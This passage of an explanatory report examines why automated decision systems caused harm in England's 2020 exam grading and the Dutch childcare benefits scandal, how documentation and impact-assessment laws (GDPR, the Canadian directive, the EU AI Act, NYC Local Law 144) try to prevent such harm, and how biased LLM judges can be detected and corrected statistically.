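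Ofqual also checked for unfairness to groups, much as the exam researchers' subgroup limits require, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. In *Annex Q* (2020), it reported that adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups overall, though richer students lost more at the top grades and poorer students lost more at the lower ones. But group averages can look fair even when the model gives a brilliant student at a historically weak school far too low a grade. One of the emails released to Schools Week (*John Dickens*, 2021) warned that the model would penalise fast-improving schools and asked what help students would get with appeals.

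Students discovered the problem as soon as they compared their results with the grades their teachers had expected. After a public outcry, officials soon abandoned the reductions and gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. This removed the unfair reductions but allowed the grade inflation that the model was meant to prevent.

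Ofqual documented England's grading model in a report of more than 300 pages, including annexes, but published it on results day, when outsiders could no longer influence the grades. England also had no individual review of grades before release. The model lowered about 25,000 results by two or more grades, and a hundred people spending ten minutes on each could have reviewed them all in about a week.

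### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software was used to select benefit applicants for checks, but people caused much of the harm afterwards. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, describes a risk-classification model that the tax administration used to select suspicious benefit applications. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using the citizenship indicator was discriminatory. Deleting it might not have solved the problem, since other data can act as a proxy for nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives postal codes as an example.

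Staff then checked the selected applications by hand. If they found an error, even a missing signature, the administration could reclaim the whole year's childcare allowance. A law professor gave the inquiry the example of a parent with a €10,000 allowance who could not account for 10% of their own contribution. Under a proportionate rule, the administration would have reclaimed €1,000, but under its "all or nothing" approach it would reclaim the full €10,000. If officials suspected malice or gross negligence, they also refused a personal repayment plan, so the parent in this example would have to repay about €417 a month for 24 months.

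The administration also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare provider of fraud, before investigating the parents individually. Managers talked of 80% of these parents being in the wrong and 20% innocent, but the inquiry found no data behind these numbers. Even a perfectly accurate risk model would not have protected parents from this practice.

Between 2012 and 2019, officials labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. A random check later found 94% of the labels unjustified by the standards of 2020. A label counted as unjustified if officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded the reason, or had not told the parents. The 94% figure therefore includes bad records as well as false accusations, and it isn't the error rate of the risk model. Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare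 subsidies scandal* (2021) cites a different count from the inquiry, in which around 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros after wrongful accusations of fraud.

The administration received good advice at least twice. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, recommended individual assessments and a reduced allowance, though he thought the strict approach was "arguable". The administration chose the strict approach, and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. In March 2017 an internal legal adviser, Ms Palmen, wrote that the administration had acted reprehensibly towards about 300 parents and should compensate them. She pointed out that officials had ignored objections for two years. The management team discussed her memo the next day without going into its substance, did not follow her advice, and failed to file the memo with its minutes.

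The parents' lawyer, an MP, the National Ombudsman and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws gradually forced the matter into public view. In August 2017 the Ombudsman recommended compensation for the 232 families he had investigated, but ministers treated the case as isolated until 2019.

The inquiry urged every state body involved to work out how to prevent a repetition and to make better information management a priority. Some witnesses wanted the law to allow more exceptions and an end to financial targets for fraud work. The administration had received €25 million for extra checks on the condition that it recouped the money every year by cutting incorrect payments, which gave it a reason to find errors. A second inquiry examined how the scandal could have happened and published its findings in *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024). DutchNews' *Childcare benefit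 report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the second inquiry's members warned the scandal could happen again unless officials changed how they viewed people's constitutional rights.

The Dutch case largely lacked properly recorded reasons and independent review of objections. Managers disregarded legal warnings. Human reviewers did check cases, but they started from the belief that the parents were probably fraudsters.

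### Would more documentation have prevented the harm?

More documents like the ones officials already had would probably have changed little unless someone had been required to act on them. The Australian and Dutch governments had written legal advice, and Ofqual had published its method at great length.

The location of the document mattered more in Australia. One witness told the royal commission that the 2014 advice, together with the government's normal checks, should have ended Robodebt at that point. If the rules had required officials to attach the advice to the budget proposal, ministers would at least have had the objection in front of them when they approved the scheme. They might plausibly have backed down. But the government kept using averaging for years after tribunals had rejected it, so wider circulation of the advice might not have prevented the wrongdoing.

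There is a stronger case for recording the evidence and reasons for each decision and letting the person concerned see them. A Michigan claimant who knew why the agency suspected fraud could have answered the accusation. A Dutch official who had to write down evidence of malice would often have had none to record. But this requirement is easy to defeat if staff can enter a stock reason, because the files will then be complete without the decisions being any better. In a memo from February 2016, Dutch officials proposed to label everyone who owed more than €3,000 as malicious or grossly negligent by default, in order to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans quickly. The inquiry could not establish what became of the proposal.

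Documentation seems to need someone with the authority to stop the system and a duty to respond. The 2011 bank guidance came closer to providing this. An AI developer could have the same problem as the Dutch tax administration if an engineer reports that an LLM judge misses a category of dangerous answers, but the release committee notes the finding and releases the model anyway.

### How far four failures can be generalised

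Investigators can use internal papers and sworn testimony to reconstruct how a failure happened, which they could not do from statistics alone. A single case is also enough to refute a sweeping claim. The Dutch scandal shows that a manual check does not guarantee protection, and Robodebt shows that accurate input data can still produce false debts.

We can't tell from four scandals how common such failures are, because parliaments don't set up inquiries into systems that work. The same selection distorts judgements about safeguards. If agencies fixed 290 of 300 automated systems after written warnings and ignored the warnings about the other ten, which became scandals, the warnings would have worked about 97% of the time. But someone who read only the ten inquiry reports would find an ignored warning in each and might conclude that written warnings are useless. Inquiries also have the benefit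 of hindsight. Palmen's memo is easy to pick out now, but it is harder to know how many other alarming memos the same managers received that turned out to be wrong.

Recommendations also come without evidence that they work. Michigan is one of the few cases where we can see what happened after an agency promised reforms, and it isn't encouraging. In a later audit described by Michigan Capitol Confidential, the state's auditors found that the agency had still not programmed MiDAS correctly. This time it had set penalties too low in 49.4% of cases and may have missed the chance to charge another $840 million. Those figures concern the size of penalties, so they don't show whether the promised staff checks reduced false accusations. To find out, the state would need reviewers who had no part in the original decisions to check random samples of fraud findings from before and after the change.

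## Impact assessments, model documents and legal duties since 2016

MiDAS, Robodebt and the Dutch risk model went into use before laws commonly required organisations to write down in advance whom an automated decision system could harm. The European Union and Canada have since made impact assessments compulsory for certain systems, and New York City has ordered employers to publish audits of their hiring software. AI researchers have also designed standard documents to accompany datasets and models. Where researchers have checked for the expected documents, many were missing, and there is little evidence about whether these documents change what developers do.

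### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. As adopted, Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person request human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

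The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a large gap. During the A-level dispute in 2020, Ofqual maintained that its grading model did not involve automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff took part. Dutch officials who checked suspicious applications by hand could have argued the same. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a person would repay, and a lender had then refused the loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A firm that uses an AI judge to score job interviews therefore can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by passing the score to a manager. Article 22 mostly doesn't apply when the judge scores a chatbot's answers, because nobody is deciding anything about a particular person.

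Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Examples include large-scale use of health data and automated assessments of people that lead to significant decisions. The organisation must describe what it will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to reduce them. If the risk would still be high, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts. It doesn't have to publish the assessment.

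In 2017, European data protection authorities listed nine warning signs, including sensitive data, large scale and new technology, and advised that a project with two of them would usually need an impact assessment. A test built from 100,000 real conversations would probably show those three signs, even though the developer makes no decision about the users.

Courts can reject a poor assessment. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found a police force's assessment of its facial recognition system inadequate under the equivalent rules for law enforcement, because the force had wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe people's right to privacy. But the force had been using the system since 2017, and the mistake came to light only through a lawsuit by a member of the public.

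### Datasheets and model cards

A developer who downloads somebody else's dataset needs to know what it is good for, and data protection law doesn't cover this. *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018 by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, pointed out that electronic components come with a datasheet on their characteristics and recommended uses, while datasets had nothing similar. It proposed that dataset creators answer questions about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and how they will distribute and maintain it. For example, they should state who paid for the dataset, what errors it has, whether the people in it consented, and which tasks it is unsuitable for. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because one aim of the questions is to make the creators think.

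Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short document to accompany trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card gives the model's intended uses, its training and evaluation data, its results and any ethical concerns. It should report results separately for different groups and for combinations of groups, such as older women. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

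A model card may still leave out a lot. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that components can behave differently once developers combine them, so the whole system needs its own description. They also recommend recording the process, such as how people labelled the test data and which reviews took place, because nobody can recover this later by examining the system. In an automated evaluation, the equivalent would be a note of why the team changed the judge's rubric, since the evaluation log would contain the new rubric but not the reason for it.

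### Canada's four impact levels

Documenting every minor tool this thoroughly would be wasteful, so Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires more of federal departments when a system could do more harm. Before putting a system into use, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the results.

Some questions concern risk, such as how long the decision's effects last and whether it affects vulnerable people. The department adds up the points and divides by the maximum to get a raw impact score. Other questions concern mitigation, such as whom the department consulted and how it will check the data. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the raw score stands. Otherwise, the department may reduce it:

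final score = 0.85 × raw score

The final score determines the level. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee responsible for the directive, has revised it several times, but the main requirements as first issued were:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely effects | Little or none | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
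| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person decides | A person decides |
| Explanation of a refusal | General information | On request | With the decision | With the decision |
| Approval to operate | No special approval | No special approval | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

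A system with a raw score of 55% starts at Level III. If its mitigation score is 79%, it stays there, and a person must make every final decision. If the mitigation score is 80%, the final score falls to about 47% and the system may make final decisions without a person. One or two generous answers could therefore remove the requirement for a human decision-maker, and the department that wants to use the system answers the questions. Outsiders can challenge the published answers, but only if they read them.

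In *Risky Analysis*, a World Privacy Forum survey of AI governance tools, Kaye and Dixon (2023) include Canada's questionnaire among several self-assessment scoring systems. They warn that such tools can create false confidence unless somebody evaluates the tools themselves. For Canada's questionnaire, that would mean checking whether Level III systems cause more harm than Level I systems.

AI developers could apply the graded approach to evaluations. A routine test of whether a chatbot formats its answers correctly needs little review, while a test that could justify releasing a dangerous model might need two outside experts and a senior person's signature.

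### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also bases duties on risk, but it judges risk mostly by what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels: banned uses, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. The high-risk group includes software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who can get a loan, so essay-scoring programs like the one in Texas would probably qualify if a European exam board used them. The Act puts most duties on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

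Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the main technical articles as amended in July 2026. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify risks from both normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before sale, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. For example, the maker of a CV sorter might set a limit of 2% on the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects. If the test finds 3%, the company can't then declare 3% good enough. But the Act doesn't specify the threshold, so a company that expects 3% could choose 5% at the start.

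Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether a system complies. An annex lists the contents, which include test logs and dated test reports signed by the people responsible. These records would help an investigator who suspected that a company had rewritten its results. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to some mid-sized ones. The public has no automatic access to the documentation.

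Test records are separate from the operating logs that Article 12 requires. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically during use, so that people can trace problems and monitor how it works. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* states that deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months would be far too short for a scheme like Robodebt, which pursued debts from years earlier. A claimant who challenged a decision after a year might find that the agency had lawfully deleted the logs.

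Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Deployers must choose overseers with suitable training and authority. The power to override the system wouldn't have helped the Dutch parents, because the officials who checked their cases already suspected them.

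Article 17 of the EU AI Act, on quality management, requires providers to have written policies, procedures and instructions, including a plan for complying with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 17*). Providers must also specify which tests they will carry out before, during and after development, and how often. Article 10 adds rules on the data they use for training and testing.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use it, who could be affected, what harm those people might suffer, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how they will handle complaints. They must then send the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies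 that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A private employer outside these groups that uses a CV sorter is exempt, although it must tell applicants about the system.

As originally worded, the European Commission's *Article 27* required this assessment to complement any data protection impact assessment the deployer had already done. Since the 2026 amendments, the deployer may cross-reference that earlier assessment or copy in its relevant parts. This avoids duplicate work but makes it easier to reuse a privacy assessment that never considered, for example, whether a benefits system treats disabled people fairly.

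None of these high-risk duties apply yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the first were due to start:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as exams, hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

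The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, so the delay left them to interpret phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" themselves.

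The technical articles have no specific rule for AI judges. If the CV sorter's maker uses one to decide which rejections were wrong, the company must document its testing, but the articles don't require it to compare the judge's verdicts with those of human recruiters. If the judge missed a third of the wrongful rejections, a system with a true rate of 3% could appear to meet the 2% threshold.

### New York City's hiring audits

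New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower than the AI Act, but it already applies. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls Local Law 144 the first law of its kind in the United States.

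The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 300 of 1,000 men pass a CV screen, and 180 of 800 women do. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the women's impact ratio is 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75. Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The following example, with 500 applicants in each group, illustrates why the combinations matter:

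| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Black men | 100 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |

Men, women, white applicants and Black applicants each have a pass rate of 25%, so the ratios by sex and by race are all 1.00. The difference appears only when sex and race are combined.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The resulting impact ratio can badly understate a difference among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores equal numbers of men and women, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. If 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the top 5%, about 6.3% of men and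 3.7% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.59.

Local Law 144 also doesn't set a minimum ratio. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, but under this law an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, so the published figure could help a rejected applicant sue. That gives an employer with a bad result a reason not to publish it.

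For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and others may use tools that the city's rules don't cover. The rules apply if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 30% and the interview 40% is therefore probably exempt, even if a low score rules out many applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules apply and don't have to publish that decision, so outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

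The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says that the Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases. These were not confirmed violations and the sample is small, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

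The city found it particularly hard to spot violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. Without disclosure, job applicants often don't know that software has screened them and so have no reason to complain, which undermines enforcement that relies on complaints.

City agencies' own AI systems pose a similar problem. A separate 2026 state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, but that number doesn't show how many tools went unreported. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment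 decision tools affect employees.

### Whether documents change what developers do

Many developers leave out the parts of a model card that matter most to someone deciding whether to use the model. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Fewer than 30% of cards gave evaluation results, according to Winecoff and Bogen's summary. Some public documents also stated the wrong licence, which could lead users to break the licence terms unknowingly.

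Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads tended to increase afterwards. If the cards caused the increase, developers have an incentive to write them. But downloads don't measure whether people chose more suitable models or used them more carefully.

Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 22 publications with empirical findings, and found little direct evidence that documentation improves governance. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with empirical findings. Proponents generally expected documents to help in four ways: by informing later users, helping teams work together, prompting ethical reflection and improving development in general. Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for their relevance and did not attempt a complete survey, so their review is a better guide to how documentation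 fails than to how often it does.

In Karen Boyd's 2021 laboratory study, practitioners who received documentation with a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a concrete plan. The study modestly supports the use of datasheets, because developers at work may have no one to prompt them. It also suggests that noticing a problem is easier than planning a response, which fits the Dutch and Australian cases.

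In another laboratory study, practitioners whose documentation tool was part of their usual software made fewer errors and noted more ethical issues than those who used a separate tool. When people without technical training used documentation to assess a model's risks, many couldn't correctly identify the model's basic purpose.

Other studies in the review suggest why real documents are often poor. Writing them rarely helps anyone get promoted, and the benefits usually go to another team. Under time pressure, people copy text from documents about different systems or leave questions blank. Some wrongly state that bias isn't relevant to their work. Others recognise a problem but lack the power to fix it. Staff at one organisation understood that racial identity is complicated, but defined race as a set of mutually exclusive categories because of business demands.

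Practitioners want to automate more of the writing. Software can copy a score or a model version into a card, but it can't explain a decision if nobody recorded the reason. Winecoff and Bogen suggest a more promising use of standard forms, in which certain answers automatically trigger a review or a required fix. For example, if a developer entered "no human validation" for an AI judge, the release process could stop until somebody had compared a sample of the judge's scores with human ones. The form would then have some of the power that the Dutch memo lacked, though a developer could get past it by entering a wrong answer.

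Audits could add an independent check on the documents, but how much an audit reveals depends on its method. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) warns that claims to have audited a system are hard to verify without agreed practices, and may give a false sense of security. Mökander spent 12 months observing an ethics audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, which also funded the research. The thesis concludes that such audits have significant limitations but, if well designed, help organisations find and reduce some ethical risks.

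### Poor design or poor enforcement

Critics who blame the design of these duties can cite Local Law 144's definition of a covered tool, which lets employers exempt themselves by adjusting the weight they give the tool's output. An employer that publishes a poor impact ratio also takes on a legal risk, and would probably avoid attention by staying silent. Stricter enforcement would catch more of the employers that are clearly covered, but it wouldn't reach those outside the definition or make the median score more informative.

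Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus mostly bought time. The legislators give a narrower explanation for the delay, blaming late standards and authorities, and say the level of protection should stay the same. Nobody can yet test either view against companies' compliance, because the duties don't apply until December 2027.

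McGregor and Hostetler (2023) also object to the design, arguing in *Data-Centric Governance* that manual reviews and documents aren't enough and that organisations should turn each requirement into a test they can run repeatedly. "Fairness", for example, could mean statistically equivalent error rates across groups. Their two cases are invented companies, one of which does everything right, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it. Making a requirement measurable evidently doesn't ensure that people meet it. New York's law already requires employers to publish a number that anyone with the data can calculate, and few have done so.

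The main evidence that enforcement is to blame is the Comptroller's review, because the state's auditors applied the same law to the same companies as the city did. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost 500 + 364 × 1,500 = $546,500. But if the chance of paying that is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is about $547, probably less than the price of an audit.

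In New York, enforcement seems to be the more immediate problem, because the city missed potential violations that other officials could find. But the law's design makes enforcement harder than necessary. If employers had to register every hiring tool and state why they considered it exempt, inspectors would have a list to check and applicants would know what to complain about. The weak incentives that Winecoff and Bogen describe better explain the shortcomings of model cards, since most developers write them voluntarily and there is often no duty to enforce.

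The New York City department responsible for Local Law 144 has gained money and staff under a new commissioner, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. The warning concerns the department's work in general, so hiring tools may not be a priority. If inspections increase and many more employers post audits, weak enforcement was probably the main reason so few did before. If employers mostly reply that the law doesn't cover their tools, the city council will need to change the law's definition of a covered tool.

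## When models grade models: errors and validation since 2023

An essay-scoring program has to be trained on essays that people have already marked, but a general-purpose language model can grade from written instructions alone. This makes an LLM judge quick to set up, but it also lets a developer use one without ever comparing its grades with people's.

### How a judge produces a score

The developer writes a rubric that defines a failure or explains what earns each mark. For each test item, software combines the rubric, the user's question and the model's answer into a prompt, with instructions for the judge model to reply in a fixed format, such as "pass" or "fail" with a short reason. The software then extracts the verdicts and averages them into a rate. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges sometimes return no valid score. A developer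 who drops those items without disclosing it may be dropping the hardest ones.

A judge can also choose between two answers, and the software then reports how often each model wins. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, showed four judges news articles, each with two summaries, and asked which summary was better. Each judge gave 2,400 verdicts, one for each combination of six pairs of summarising models, 200 articles and two orders of presentation.

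### Agreement with people

In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a benchmark with human verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of pairs, about as often as people agreed with each other. The use of LLMs as judges spread quickly afterwards.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 more recent judges on the same benchmark. Raw agreement was still only 79% to 85%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement like the weighted version used for essays, was 0.38 to 0.51.

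Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to win, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Their raw agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and kappa probably includes them. Much of the gap may therefore come from judges picking a winner where people saw a tie.

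A judge's ranking also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct verdicts. Kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A published ranking is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise dangerous medical advice.

### Position, length and authorship

Swapping the order of two answers can't change which is better, so a judge that reverses its verdict after a swap must be wrong at least once. When Zarei and colleagues made their judges pick a winner, swapping the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

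This happens mostly when two texts are close in quality, according to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which used texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. That is only partly reassuring, because when developers compare a new model with its predecessor, the outputs will often be close in quality.

A judge can have little position bias on one task and a lot on another. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first answer at a rate four percentage points away from 50%. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries and found 908 cases in which the order affected its verdict. In both orders, the model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these cases and whichever came first in one.

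Rerunning the test doesn't expose position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, nearly always repeated their verdicts but favoured one position by more than ten percentage points.

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. Zarei and colleagues also let judges answer "equal" and made them reflect on each criterion before deciding, which together cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Some of this improvement comes from judges answering "equal" instead of choosing, so the figures don't show that the remaining choices are better. When a judge grades one answer at a time, there is no pair to swap, but the rubric still lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*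 (2026) tests whether this order affects the grade by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

Studies disagree on whether model judges favor longer answers. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, but only 57% when the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Neither result separates the effect of length from that of quality, because a longer answer may contain more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the two by expanding answers in ways that should not have improved them. Three judges preferred the longer versions, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 where zero means no preference, while Claude slightly preferred the originals (−0.12). A developer could run the same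 test on its own judge with a modest number of padded answers.

Judges might also favour their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that this preference disappeared when judges didn't know whose work they were scoring. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised the score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. Evaluators should therefore hide authorship from judges. This may not be enough for written answers, since *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that an answer's style also influences self-preference.

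### Judging research proposals

A stable verdict can still be wrong, and on some questions the best model judges do little better than chance. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. *TASTE* then tested models on 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. No other model clearly beat chance.

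Position was again part of the problem, as swapping the proposals moved models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that answered the question that had prompted them, despite an instruction in the rubric not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance as judges on this test, although Baig and colleagues place both at the frontier on general agent benchmarks. A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the models' ranking means little.

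### Correcting a judge's errors

Return to the developer with 100,000 test conversations, and suppose that 1% of the answers are failures. The judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable answers | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The judge classifies about 95% of the conversations correctly, but it flags 5.85% of them as failures, nearly six times the true rate. Only 900 of its 5,850 flags, about 15%, are correct.

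A developer who knows both error rates can undo the bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that was designed for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here, that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to the estimated false-alarm rate. An estimate of 5.5% would give a corrected rate of 0.4%, and an estimate of 4.5% would give 1.6%.

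The developer has to estimate both error rates from human labels. A random sample of 500 conversations contains only about five real failures on average, and there is about a one in eight chance that it contains two or fewer. If the judge catches four out of five, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The false-alarm rate is estimated from the other 495 or so conversations and is still uncertain by about two percentage points either way, which is far too imprecise for the correction.

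Stratified sampling makes better use of the same number of labels. Staff could read 250 flagged and 250 unflagged conversations, then weight the results by the size of each group. The flagged half would contain about 38 real failures, enough to estimate reasonably well what share of flags are correct.

Missed failures are harder to find, because there are only 100 among the 94,150 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 250 would contain none about three times in four, and finding none would not rule out more than 1,000 missed failures. To measure the catch rate, staff should oversample conversations where misses are more likely, such as those that the judge nearly flagged or that a different judge flagged. They could also collect known failures from complaints and past incidents. With 250 of those, a catch rate of 90% would have a margin of error of less than four percentage points.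 But failures that people have already noticed are probably easier to catch, so the result may overstate the judge's catch rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge with human labels without estimating the catch rate. It starts from the judge's rate on the whole test and adjusts it by the average difference between people and the judge on a random sample:

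estimate = judge's rate on everything + (human rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

If people find five failures in the 500 and the judge flags 29, the estimate is 5.85% + (1.0% − 5.8%) = 1.05%.

The judge's false alarms add noise to this estimate. PPI++, a refinement that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares with the 1978 formula, therefore gives the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

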